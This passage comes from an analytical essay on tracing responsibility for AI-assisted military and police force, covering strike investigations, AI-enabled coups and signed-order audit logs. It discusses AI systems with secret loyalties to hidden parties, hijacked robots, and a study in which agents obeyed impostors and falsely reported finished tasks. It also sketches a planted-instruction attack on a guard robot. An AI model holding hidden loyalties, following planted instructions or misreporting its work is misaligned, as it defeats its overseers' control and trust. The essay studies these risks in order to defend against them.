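The 2003 shootdowns were the most automated in the table, yet the public knows more about why a Patriot destroyed the Tornado than about any single death that followed from a Lavender recommendation. A human officer is supposed to have approved each of the Lavender strikes. How much an army disclosed seems to have depended more on who was asking than on the machine involved. A close ally wanted to know about the Tornado, and an international charity and a large newspaper kept asking about Kunduz and Kabul. Nobody comparable spoke for the retreating fighters killed in Libya.

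These seven cases cannot settle the matter, because they became famous for different reasons and involved different armies, wars and victims as well as different machines. But they are evidence against the simple claim that more automation makes it harder to find out who decided.

### What secrecy, distance and divided work explain

Secrecy accounts for most of the missing names. The strikes in Kunduz and Kabul involved no target-recommendation software, yet their decision-makers are nearly as anonymous as those behind Minab. The Pentagon's investigators seem to have reconstructed the Minab chain in some detail, including the analyst's 2019 remarks. Most of that chain is recorded but not public, and better logs inside Maven would not make it public.

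Military strikes also separated commanders from the people they hit before AI was involved. The controller in Kunduz could not see the hospital, and the people who watched Ahmadi's car never spoke to him. Drones and missiles keep the officer who gives the order out of sight of the people below, whether or not software recommended the target, so survivors have no face, voice or badge to help them identify that officer.

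In 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, divided staff work led to an error much like the one at Minab. American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. It had used a faulty method to locate the agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the target and telephoned colleagues, but nobody stopped the attack. Reviewers each assumed that someone else had checked the target. These failures led to an unintended strike on a protected building without any AI. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six.

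This comparison complicates the case for blaming Maven for the deaths in Minab, but it does not show that the software was not at fault. The people in 1999 did their checks badly, but they at least knew that humans had to do them.

### What the machine adds

A Patriot battery's classification algorithm acts as a standing order to treat objects that move in a certain way as missiles. People wrote that order long before the war, without knowing where it would apply, and the crew in Kuwait may never have heard of them. An investigator can ask the crew why they trusted the screen, but only the people who wrote the criteria can explain why a Tornado counted as a missile. A human sentry also follows rules of engagement that someone wrote, but the sentry can read and repeat them, which a Patriot operator could hardly do with the algorithm.

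A landmine acts as a much simpler standing order to kill whoever steps on it. Oxford Political Review cites a commission that ruled on claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia and awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from mines. The commission did not accept that the absence of a human at the moment of explosion broke the chain of responsibility. The award was against the Eritrean state, so the commission did not have to find out which soldier had laid which mine. The soldier's identity would matter a great deal in a case against an individual commander, where the legal tests of command responsibility apply.

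Faster decisions give investigators less to examine. An officer who studies a building for two days leaves notes, questions and emails, and colleagues remember his doubts. If he approves a recommendation in 20 seconds, even a complete record may contain only a login and a time, with nothing to show what he thought. When Maven cut hours of staff work to minutes, it also removed some of the conversations in which someone might have mentioned a school.

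People can resist a machine's judgment under time pressure if they have information it lacks. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles and the system showed only a handful. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide, no link to the network, and no such reason to doubt their system. A fair judgment of the crew would have to consider whoever sent them out in that condition.

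Contractors' software adds people from outside the military to the chain of command. In Minab, some officers apparently thought the software checked whether the intelligence was current, while its maker says it did not. Each side can honestly say that the other was responsible for the check. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps the main responsibility for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. An investigator would therefore need the contract, the training material and an account of what Palantir's staff told officers in person. The company employs former senior officers, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, to keep the software running.

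Allies can extend the chain in a similar way. The Cove describes a fictional scenario, possible with existing technology, in which an Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's model. The recommendation is based on information gathered by foreign analysts he has never met. If the strike goes wrong, he will be easy to identify, but the people who built the case against the target answer to another government.

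The machine's clearest effect in these cases is that important decisions are made earlier and by other organisations. Whoever confirmed the target can then be blamed for failures they had little control over, a position known as a "moral crumple zone". There seems to be no published case in which software prevented investigators with full access to an army's people and records from identifying the decision-maker. This is only weak reassurance, because so few investigations of this kind have been published.

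### How far the investigations can be trusted

Most of this evidence comes from armies that investigated themselves. Cooper ordered the inquiry into the Minab attack, which his own command had carried out. Said, who investigated the Kabul strike, had taken no part in it but worked for the same department as those who had. Internal reports are valuable because investigators can demand classified records that no journalist will see, but the institution under suspicion decides what investigators may ask and how much of their findings to release.

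On 1 March 2026, in the same war, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The US Army's report on the strike is long but discloses little. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) says it runs to nearly 400 pages, with more than 50 entirely blank and many witnesses' names removed. The report concluded that the Army had made every effort to protect the soldiers, which conflicts with some of the sworn statements in it. The Army briefed the families in person, but CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that several were frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability.

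The report recommended no discipline, but that does not clear anyone of wrongdoing. An official told the Associated Press that the inquiry covered the facts of the attack and that identifying misconduct would have required another type of inquiry, according to IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. A wounded major publicly accused two generals of ignoring warnings, in a complaint to Congress. His allegations remain unproven, and neither general answered CBS's requests for comment. If the families of American soldiers need a whistleblower to learn who chose the site, families in Minab have little reason to expect more from the same system.

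The UN mission interviewed 73 people for its report and studied satellite pictures and weapon fragments, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), by the campaigning outlet YAC News. It concluded from this evidence that the school was the intended point of impact and that a Tomahawk had struck it. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators contacted Washington three times and received no reply. Missile fragments can show outside investigators which country fired, but not who approved the target or what Maven displayed on the screen.

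Journalists fill part of the gap with anonymous sources. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the inquiry and to more than two dozen other people, so its account is unlikely to be invented. But officials choose what to reveal, and those who opposed Hegseth's staff cuts or dislike Palantir's influence have a reason to emphasize those factors. An officer may also prefer to say that his colleagues relied too much on software because that sounds better than saying they did not look. Abraham's six sources could have described the worst habits of their own units accurately without knowing how the rest of the army worked.

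The final Pentagon report could settle some of these questions about Minab. A provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so the 30 days would not begin until it says the investigation is complete.

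## Obedient machines and secretly controlled forces

The armies in these investigations withheld names, delayed reports and sometimes gave false accounts. But as far as anyone has shown, the officers who were supposed to control their weapons did control them. An outsider would find it harder to trace who commanded a force of machines that secretly obeyed somebody else. If the machines openly obeyed one leader, command would be easier to trace, but there might be nobody in the force who could object to his orders.

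### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest argument that this could happen. It starts from the observation that nobody seizes or keeps power alone. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people. Whoever controlled the replacements could make them loyal to one person or a small group, who could then take over a country without anyone else's support.

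In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain why support matters so much in an ordinary coup. Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince each unit that the others have already joined them, for instance by seizing a radio station and announcing victory. If the bluff works, a small part of the army can prevail over a majority that preferred the old government. Plotters would not have to persuade robots that were already set up to obey them.

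Forethought's argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. When its report came out in April 2025, it considered military systems neither autonomous nor widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. But plotters would not need a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

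The step about loyalty is more open to question. Judges, legislators and officers would presumably object to robots that obeyed only the president, and Forethought expects pressure to make such robots follow the law. But it gives several reasons why that pressure might fail. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable case for demanding obedience, an army at war may buy robots in a hurry, and designers may tell a robot to obey both the law and the president without specifying which comes first. These reasons make the danger plausible but don't establish how likely it is.

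A leader could also abuse obedient machines without staging a coup. Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour could let them enforce the law selectively against opponents. A mayor who wants a rival followed usually has to ask police officers, and one of them may refuse or call a newspaper. If the city's patrol cars carry plate readers, one person with a login can add the rival's plate to the watch list.

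### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and hacking

Someone could gain personal command of a robotic force in three main ways. Under *open loyalty*, the machines put one leader's orders above everything else, and their buyers know it. Under *secret loyalty*, an AI system has a hidden disposition to serve a person other than its lawful superiors. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reserves the phrase for sophisticated cases, in which the system works towards that person's goals in many different situations without waiting for a signal. Forethought thinks the person is most likely to be an executive of the company that develops the AI, but could also be an official or an agent of a foreign state. The third way is hacking, in which an attacker takes over machines that had been loyal to their proper commanders.

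Suppose two hundred armed patrol robots guard a capital city. On the night after a disputed election, they surround the parliament and let nobody in. The blockade would look much the same to a passer-by whether the robots were obeying their official commanders or someone who secretly controlled them, but a well-placed observer might notice some differences.

| | Open loyalty to the president | Secret loyalty to someone else | Hacking |
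|---|---|---|---|
| Before that night | The rules on whose orders count may be public, and officials may have resigned over them | Nothing unusual; the robots passed their tests | Nothing unusual, or a few unexplained faults |
| During the blockade | The robots obey the president and ignore a court order to leave | The robots ignore their commander, who seems as surprised as everyone else | Some robots shut down, and others ignore their commander |
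| In the log | An order from the president | No order, or a false reason such as a bomb threat | An order under a stolen login, or a gap |
| First suspect | The president | The commander, or a software fault | The commander, or a foreign state |

With open loyalty, everyone may know who gave the order, but the robots are keeping out the legislature that could have held him to account. In the other two cases, somebody has disguised the chain of command, and the commander may take the blame for a blockade he tried to stop.

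The commander could also be lying. If he ordered the blockade himself and it failed, he could blame a hacker, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this unless the robots accepted only authenticated orders. A secret loyalty might also never produce anything as dramatic as a blockade. If robots only failed to report one man's lorries at the port, nobody would have a reason to investigate. Auditors cannot yet count on finding every secret loyalty, and Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main defences significantly underdeveloped.

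### Two refusals

Forethought assumes that soldiers' ability to refuse orders restrains their leaders. One of the best-documented refusals is that of Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army during the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A military court tried him in 1990. A video of the six-hour trial first appeared online in November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), which the organisation also published in English as *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025).

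On 18 May 1989 Xu, who had just passed a kidney stone, left hospital to receive his orders. His superiors wanted 15,000 of his soldiers, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, in Beijing by 20 May to enforce martial law. Xu objected that this was a mass political movement and needed a political solution. He said the lines are clear in combat, but here good and bad people were mixed together, and soldiers would be among ordinary citizens. He refused to take part. A superior told him he should still pass on the order, so he telephoned it to his political commissar and left others to decide who would command.

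Xu's refusal didn't stop the operation. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* reports that soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates, on 3 and 4 June. Xu's lawyer called his conduct "passive non-execution" and stressed that he had not obstructed the troops. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

Yet the prosecutors treated the refusal as dangerous. They read out foreign news reports about it and leaflets from Tiananmen Square that called Xu a hero, and argued that he had encouraged the protesters. This fits Singh's theory, because a general's refusal shows other soldiers that the army is not united. The trial, which happened only because Xu refused, also produced unusually good evidence about the chain of command. Witnesses named the officers who had conveyed the order, and Xu's handwritten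 notes recorded what the leaders had said and a plan to deploy 50,000 troops. The public did not see this evidence for 36 years, and Xu disputed some of the words that witnesses attributed to him.

Refusal had more effect in Moscow in August 1991. Senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and sent tanks into the capital, where the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, held out in the parliament building. Major Sergei Yevdokimov brought some of his battalion's tanks over to Yeltsin's side. Officers of Alpha, a special unit of the KGB, were unwilling to storm the building, and several senior generals had doubts. The coup collapsed within three days. Participants later disagreed about whether anyone had given a final order to attack, so the chain of command remained unclear.

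The refusals were only part of the reason for the collapse. Large crowds also surrounded the parliament, and the plotters hesitated. But the contrast with Beijing suggests that one general who steps aside matters less than several units that visibly hold back at the same time. Xu's superiors could work around him because the rest of the army moved.

### Soldiers who obeyed

Soldiers have also carried out plainly unlawful orders. On 29 October 1956 an Israeli border police commander told his officers to shoot anyone outdoors after a curfew that many farm workers had not heard about. In the village of Kafr Qasim, one platoon killed nearly fifty people on their way home. Most of the other platoon commanders in the area found ways to let people through. An Israeli court later convicted eight of the policemen and held that soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

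The units at Kafr Qasim and in the nearby villages had the same order, but their officers handled it differently. If identical robots had enforced the curfew, they would probably have behaved alike, so either all the villages would have been spared or none. Replacing people with copies of one machine removes this variety, even if the machine is more humane on average.

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A few soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter crew landed to protect some of the survivors, but most of the killing went ahead. The Army concealed the massacre for more than a year. It came to light largely because Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been there, heard about it from men who had, and wrote to Congress. Lieutenant William Calley said that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered the killings. Medina denied it,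 and a court-martial acquitted him.

Even soldiers who obey an order can later become witnesses, although their testimony may not settle who gave it. A robot can keep a more exact record than a frightened young soldier, but it will not report what its unit did unless somebody has designed it to do so.

These four cases are famous, so they cannot show how often soldiers refuse. But they suggest that human troops are an unreliable restraint on their leaders, which weakens Forethought's argument somewhat. A country that replaced its soldiers with obedient machines would lose a check that had already failed many times. It would also lose most of its witnesses, which may matter more to anyone trying to trace a hidden chain of command.

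### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

One proposal, from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in *Law-Following AI*, is to build AI systems that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their employers into trouble. Under the proposal, the law would impose duties on the AI system itself without making it a legal person with rights of its own. It would also bar systems that haven't been shown to follow the law from certain government roles, as it already bars some people with criminal records.

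O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a prison warden who wants to make an example of a disrespectful prisoner. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the man's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under section 1983. But an AI warden is not a "person" under that law, the medical staff are innocent because it deceived them, and the state is immune, so the prisoner has nobody to sue. The example assumes that no official was at fault for putting the system in charge. A good lawyer would look for such an official, but under *Iqbal* the prisoner would have to prove that official's own misconduct.

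Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current AI systems can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. They do not claim that these systems will obey the law, and present methods give no strong guarantee that they will. A system that reliably does what its owner wants will break the law if the owner wants it to. Experiments by Köbis and colleagues support this concern. The AI models they tested followed orders to cheat far more often than people did, although an explicit ban reduced the cheating.

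The proposal also still needs to attract agreement. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically evaluates its legal foundations and technical feasibility. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal over three days in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without attempting to describe a consensus.

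Xu's case is a difficult test for law-following machines. China's constitution allowed the government to impose martial law in parts of Beijing, which it did two days after Xu received his order, and the court treated his refusal as a crime. A robot that followed Chinese law as the courts understood it might have driven into the city, though it might still have refused to fire on unarmed people. Xu had refused out of conscience and professional judgement. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that building machines that follow the law is more legitimate than building machines that follow someone's moral values. Their argument is persuasive where voters can change the law, but less so where rulers write it for themselves.

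Even when the law is good, refusal may not be enough to stop a coup. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if a tenth of the machines were secretly loyal to the coup's leader and the rest did nothing in a crisis. Robots that only refused to take part, as Xu did, would leave the loyal tenth unopposed. Forethought also recommends that AI systems alert independent people, such as legislators, when someone asks for help with a coup. This would replace some of the witnesses that automation removes, if the plotters could not switch off the alerts.

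### Several suppliers, several commanders

A second reply is to buy the machines from several suppliers, so that nobody can control the whole force by corrupting one company. Forethought adds that this achieves little if all the suppliers rely on AI from the same developer. Davidson's example shows another limit. If an army divides its orders equally among ten independent suppliers, each supplies a tenth of its robots, which could be enough for a coup if the rest of the robots stay idle. Those other robots, or human troops, would have to be able to stop them.

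Buying from several suppliers also doesn't prevent open loyalty. If a president insists that every robot put his orders first, ten companies can comply as easily as one. Forethought proposes dividing command among more people. Each officer could control only a small group of robots, so a general would have to persuade many officers. Alternatively, several people could have to approve an order before a large group acted on it. Either arrangement would restore some of the people who might refuse an order.

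Forethought tentatively suggests a stricter rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. This would not affect most of an army's foreign operations, but it would rule out nearly every armed police patrol robot that could choose its own targets, since police deal mostly with citizens.

### How many people robots still need

Today's robots also need many people to run them. Even Miami-Dade's driverless car was to carry a deputy. Recent American approvals let one pilot fly at most four drones, so a thousand drones in the air would need 250 pilots at a time, or 750 to cover a day in three shifts, plus people to repair the drones and replace their batteries. A plotter would have to persuade or deceive many of these people.

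This reply is sound for now, but it depends on drones needing many pilots, and manufacturers are trying to reduce that number. If one pilot could supervise a hundred drones, thirty pilots would be enough for the whole day, and a leader could handpick thirty loyal people. Besides flight safety, regulators could consider how many people would have to go along with any misuse of the fleet.

### Who writes the rules

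A machine that refuses some orders needs a rule for which ones to refuse. Whoever writes that rule gives a standing order to the entire force and can, in effect, overrule its generals. Building robots that refuse orders may therefore shift command to a programmer, company lawyer or committee the public has never heard of.

O'Keefe and colleagues have a partial answer, because legislatures write the law in public and courts interpret it. But somebody still has to decide how a robot should act when the law is unclear. Forethought considers three ways of doing this and finds a danger in each. The robot could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that person might have had intentions that no other reader could detect. It could defer to a committee, but the committee might stage its own coup. Or it could interpret the text itself, but someone might find an unforeseen loophole.

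Human forces face the same uncertainty, but they do not all resolve it the same way. Forethought observes that if a supreme court suddenly claimed the powers of the legislature and the president, the army would probably ignore it. Nobody would need to write that rule down, because soldiers would recognise the claim as absurd. Forethought's main recommendation is to test machines and their rules against as many strange and controversial cases as possible before deploying them. This would catch some mistakes, but the testers would still need to decide what the right answers were.

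People disagree about when even human soldiers should disobey. Parsons (2025) argues that an army's duty to obey civilian leaders is not absolute, and that political neutrality requires disobedience in some extraordinary circumstances. Kori Schake and Jason Smith sharply criticised this view. An army can leave the dispute unresolved for decades when its soldiers are human, because each officer can decide for himself if the situation arises. If it buys robots, someone has to decide before delivery how they will respond, and that person may be outside the army's chain of command.

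## Technical records that name the person who gave the order

The people who decide in advance which orders a robot will obey can also require it to keep evidence of who gave each order. The robot would reject any instruction without a named person's digital signature, and it would keep a log that nobody could alter without being detected. The basic techniques are decades old and banks and websites use them every day, but using them to trace command over robots is still mostly a proposal.

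### A signed order, step by step

Suppose a police chief wants a driverless patrol car to read number plates downtown between 6 pm and midnight. Her identity card holds a secret number called a private key, and her force publishes a matching public key. When she signs the order, software reduces it to a *digest*, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the order. The card combines the digest with the private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the order, but producing a valid signature requires the private key. The force issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to the chief.

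The chief then delegates part of her authority by signing a credential that lets a lieutenant choose the car's route within the downtown area. He may narrow the order to six streets but can't add one across the river. If A₀ is the set of actions the chief permits, A₁ the set the lieutenant permits and A₂ the set open to the car, then A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀. Everyone above the car has therefore permitted everything it can do under the order. None of them can truthfully say that it went beyond their instructions, although they may have permitted an act without asking for it.

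Before the car acts, its software checks the signatures, dates and limits. It will not switch on the plate reader in a seventh street unless someone with wider authority signs an exception.

Finally, the software writes the action to a log in which each entry contains a digest of the one before, a short code computed from that entry's contents. If somebody rewrites entry 40, its digest no longer matches the copy in entry 41. A forger who controls the whole log could recompute all the later digests, so a court or inspector needs to hold a recent digest that the forger cannot change. Even then, the log cannot show events that the software never recorded.

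The companies that issue certificates identifying websites already enter them in public logs of this type. In 2015 Google found a logged certificate for its own domain that it had not authorised, and Symantec, the security company responsible, dismissed the employees involved. Google caught the mistake because it could read the log and knew which certificates it had requested. Someone stopped because of a patrol car's alert usually has no access to the police log and would not know which entry was wrong.

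### Delegated credentials and an event chain

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much fuller version of this scheme, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, for software agents, robots, drones and weapons. A register links each machine to the person or organisation legally responsible for it, and a signed mandate sets out what the machine may do.

In a military system, the mandate would also name an accountable officer. Australia's defence department already requires an accountable officer for every function that uses AI, and requires officers to document each delegation of authority. Blycha and colleagues would turn these records into credentials that a machine can check.

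Their example is a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. A planner writes the mission plan in the usual military format and adds rules that software can apply. An officer signs the plan by approving it, and the system records that officer as the person who set the drone's limits. A component separate from the AI, the "legal interlock", tests each manoeuvre before the drone carries it out.

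The interlock can allow an action, deny it, refer it to a person or forward it to another part of the system. A person who receives a referral sees the exact action proposed and the chain of authority behind it. Their approval covers only that action. For some uses of force, the rules can require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer. Software that learns from past decisions may tighten the limits but not loosen them.

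Each time, the interlock records the machine's identity, the rule and version it applied, the result, the time, and a digest of the data involved. A *governance event chain* links these records to the approvals and delegations behind them. If a commander withdraws the authority of a drone that directs twenty others, the credentials of all twenty lapse too, because they derive from that drone's credentials. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), revocation also passes down the whole chain. Blycha and colleagues also register the state of the machine's software, so that an unauthorised update can end its authority. A robot that rewrote its own rules while operating, like Matthias's Mars vehicle, would need someone's approval to keep patrolling.

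Other 2026 proposals share the central idea. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires every step of delegated authority to be traceable to a grant by a human. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership from delegation. In its example, Alice is the accountable owner of a trading program, but the program's permission to trade up to $50,000 lasts only for a fixed period. Similarly, a sheriff could be accountable for a robot for years, while a supervisor's order to it might expire at midnight.

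*ARC* (2026), which is specifically about robots, ties each authorisation to one robot, one type of task and one site. Permission to move goods around a warehouse would not cover the same work in a care home. A city that adopted this rule could not move a robot from a parking garage to a protest unless somebody signed for it.

No results yet show that such a system would make a police force or army easier to hold to account. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without their architecture, but they have not published the results. They describe the protections the architecture is supposed to provide against failures as "design claims", which still need formal proof and an analysis of possible attacks.

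In the nearest test they cite, Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino placed a layer of fixed rules around four AI models giving advice in the public sector. Across about 12,600 scored answers, the layer improved every model. In an earlier study, a simpler layer narrowed the range of refusal rates among ten models from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9. These results support keeping the rules outside the model. But the larger test covered single answers to questions, and its researchers exclude autonomous agents from their recommendations.

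### Why the AI should not check its own orders

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to rely on an AI system to work out which messages really come from its commander, although that would be simpler. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing six software agents that could send email, manage files and run programs. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and impersonating an owner sometimes worked. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not.

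The study cannot show how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and had given the agents very wide access, including the ability to rewrite their own instructions. The agents also resisted some of the attacks. But if a patrol robot accepted a message forged in the lieutenant's name, its log would name the wrong person. If the robot also wrote its own account, the log could describe a patrol that never took place. A separate component should therefore check the signatures and record data directly from the sensors and motors.

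Checking signatures does not stop every impostor. *Delegation Without Trust* describes an attack in which an authorized agent reads text planted by an attacker and uses its authority for the attacker's purpose. Suppose a guard robot is allowed to open a gate for deliveries, and a thief holds up a sign that its software treats as an instruction to open the gate. The log would show a valid order from the lieutenant and an action within its limits, but it would not name the thief whose instruction the robot followed.

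### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

Signed orders record who authorised a machine to act, and a flight recorder preserves what happened afterwards. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots, the *ethical black box*. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that it would store the internal states of the software that governs a robot's ethical decisions, so that an accident investigator could find out exactly why the robot chose wrongly. This is plausible for a robot that follows explicit rules but optimistic for one that runs on a large neural network, because an investigator could have every internal state and still struggle to work out the reason for the choice.

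In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a first draft standard, offered for discussion, for robots that interact with people. The recorder, a device or piece of software, would securely store sensor data, movements and control decisions for use after accidents and near misses.

Such a black box would preserve the photograph and the misread digit in the number-plate case, but it would not identify the administrator who had accepted the threshold months earlier unless its designers added a link to his order. Access to the recording could also be restricted. Blycha and colleagues note that international aviation rules reserve cockpit voice recordings for accident and incident investigations unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to such investigations. Similar protection might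 encourage operators to cooperate with safety investigators, but it could also keep the recording from the driver's lawyer.

The IEEE, an international engineering association, approved standard 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems in 2021. It sets transparency levels from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. Separate scales are useful because a robot that an investigator can easily understand may still baffle a passer-by. A police force could write the levels it wants into a contract and have an assessor test the robot against them.

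The standard is voluntary, and it mainly concerns whether people can find out what a system does and why. A robot could meet a high level of the standard by explaining that it followed a man because he had stood by a cash machine for ten minutes, even if it didn't identify who chose the ten-minute threshold.

### What a drone broadcasts

The United States already requires most drones to identify themselves by radio. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which has applied to operators since September 2023, requires a standard drone to broadcast an identifier, its position and speed, the position of its control station, the time, and whether there is an emergency. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires the drone to keep broadcasting from takeoff to shutdown. If the broadcast stops, the pilot must land as soon as practicable.

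Most personal wireless devices within range should be able to receive a drone's remote identification signal, according to *Remote Identification*, a guide by the law firm Rupprecht Law. But the required message does not include anyone's name. It contains either the drone's serial number or a session ID, which gives the operator more privacy. Rupprecht Law says only the FAA and authorised law enforcement can match either one to the registration database.

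A resident who picks up the signal from a police drone may have to ask the police whose drone it is. Even matching the signal to a registration would identify only the registered owner, presumably the police force, and not the pilot on duty or the dispatcher who sent the drone. The control station's position may be more helpful. If it is on the roof of police headquarters, the resident can probably infer that the police are flying the drone.

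The FAA originally proposed that drones also send this information over the internet to a service company, but it dropped the requirement from the final rule. Because a radio broadcast does not create a central record, someone who learns a week later that a drone hovered over her garden cannot look it up unless somebody nearby saved the signal.

The operating rules contain no standing exemption for police, although the head of the FAA can authorise exceptions. The FAA (2025) tells public safety agencies applying for one type of waiver that they must have remote identification unless it has agreed otherwise in writing. According to DroneSense, which supplies drone software to police, an agency seeking permission for covert flights sends the FAA a letter of justification, the FAA considers each request individually, and the permission expires after two or three years. During that time a force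 might make many covert flights that nobody outside it reviews. Manufacturers may also build drones for the federal government without remote identification.

### The wrongly flagged plate with signed records

If the city in the number-plate case had used signed orders, a tamper-evident log and a black box, an investigator with full access might have found records like the invented ones below.

| Record | Contents | What the investigator could establish |
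|---|---|---|
| Deployment order | Chief's signature, 14 months before; plate reading allowed; no minimum match threshold | Who put the car on the street, and that she set no minimum |
| Use policy, version 1 | Deputy chief's signature, 12 months before; the space for who compares picture and plate is blank | Who left the duty unassigned |
| Threshold setting | Systems administrator's signature, 11 months before; vendor's default of 80 per cent | Who accepted the low threshold, and when |
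| Watch-list entry | Signature of a detective in another town, 6 days before; number of the theft report | That the police were looking for a different plate |
| Route order | Patrol lieutenant's signature, 3 days before | Why the car was in that street |
| Black-box data | Photograph, misread digit and match score of 83 per cent, 11.10 pm | That a threshold of 95 per cent would have prevented the alert |
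| Confirmation | Operator's own signature, 11.10 pm; picture open for four seconds; 90th alert of the shift | Who confirmed the alert, how long he had the picture open and how busy he was |
| Dispatch order | Sergeant's signature, 11.12 pm; radio recording attached | Who ordered the high-risk stop |

The driver had no way of finding the administrator, but the investigator could now reach that person within minutes. If the chief's order had set a minimum of 95 per cent, the software could also have prevented the alert by rejecting the administrator's setting and referring the change to the chief. She might have approved it without much thought, but she would have had to sign for it.

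The records do not show whether 80 per cent was a reasonable threshold or whether the sergeant had grounds for a high-risk stop. They also do not cover the most frightening part of the evening, when officers drew their guns, because the car's software does not control the officers. Evidence about their actions would still come from body cameras and witnesses.

A senior officer's false report of theft would still pass every check, but it would carry his signature, so once someone questioned it, the investigator would have a name. *Law at the Speed of AI* and similar designs can make a lie traceable but cannot detect it. *ARC* similarly notes that a digest of a robot assessment can show that the record existed at a certain time and has not changed, but not that the assessor was competent.

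### Shared logins and careless approval

A digital signature shows which key was used to sign an order, but not who used it. In 2025 a police force outside Chicago said that a federal drug agent had used one of its detectives' passwords to search number-plate cameras for immigration purposes. Anyone who relied on the log alone would have blamed the detective. Personal cards and fingerprint readers make it harder to sign in as someone else, but staff in a busy control room may still leave one operator signed in all night. A force could compare signatures with duty rosters and door records, which would at least reveal orders signed with the key of someone who was on holiday.

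A genuine signature may also be given with little thought. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their system would record an approval given without evaluation but would not prevent it. The system can limit how many decisions reach one person and, when too many arrive, narrow what the machine may do or require a second approver, but these measures do not ensure that anyone looks at the picture.

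Better records could even strengthen a moral crumple zone by making the operator easier to blame. The log should therefore include the operator's workload, the time available for each alert, and the signature of whoever set the staffing level.

### Who keeps the log

Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, relying on records from Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing. Fujitsu also held the detailed data that defendants needed to challenge the system. After an accident involving a patrol robot, the robot's vendor, or a police force that keeps its own logs, could likewise hold the data that others need to challenge its account.

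Blycha and colleagues want the register to be independent of everyone who builds or deploys the machines, but they have not settled whether it must also be independent of the companies that hold the detailed records. Much of their protection against false records comes from having two organisations record each transaction. If one bank records a payment of £500 and the other records £5,000, the mismatch shows that something is wrong.

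A driver at the roadside has no system of his own to record the encounter. Blycha and colleagues list acts that no second party records, along with forged or suppressed records, among the weaknesses they still have to analyse. A design intended mainly for business would therefore lose one of its best checks when a police force used it on the public. As a partial substitute, the force could send a digest of its log to a court every hour. The court could then detect later changes to the log without reading it, but could not detect events that the force never logged.

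### Classified records and lost communications

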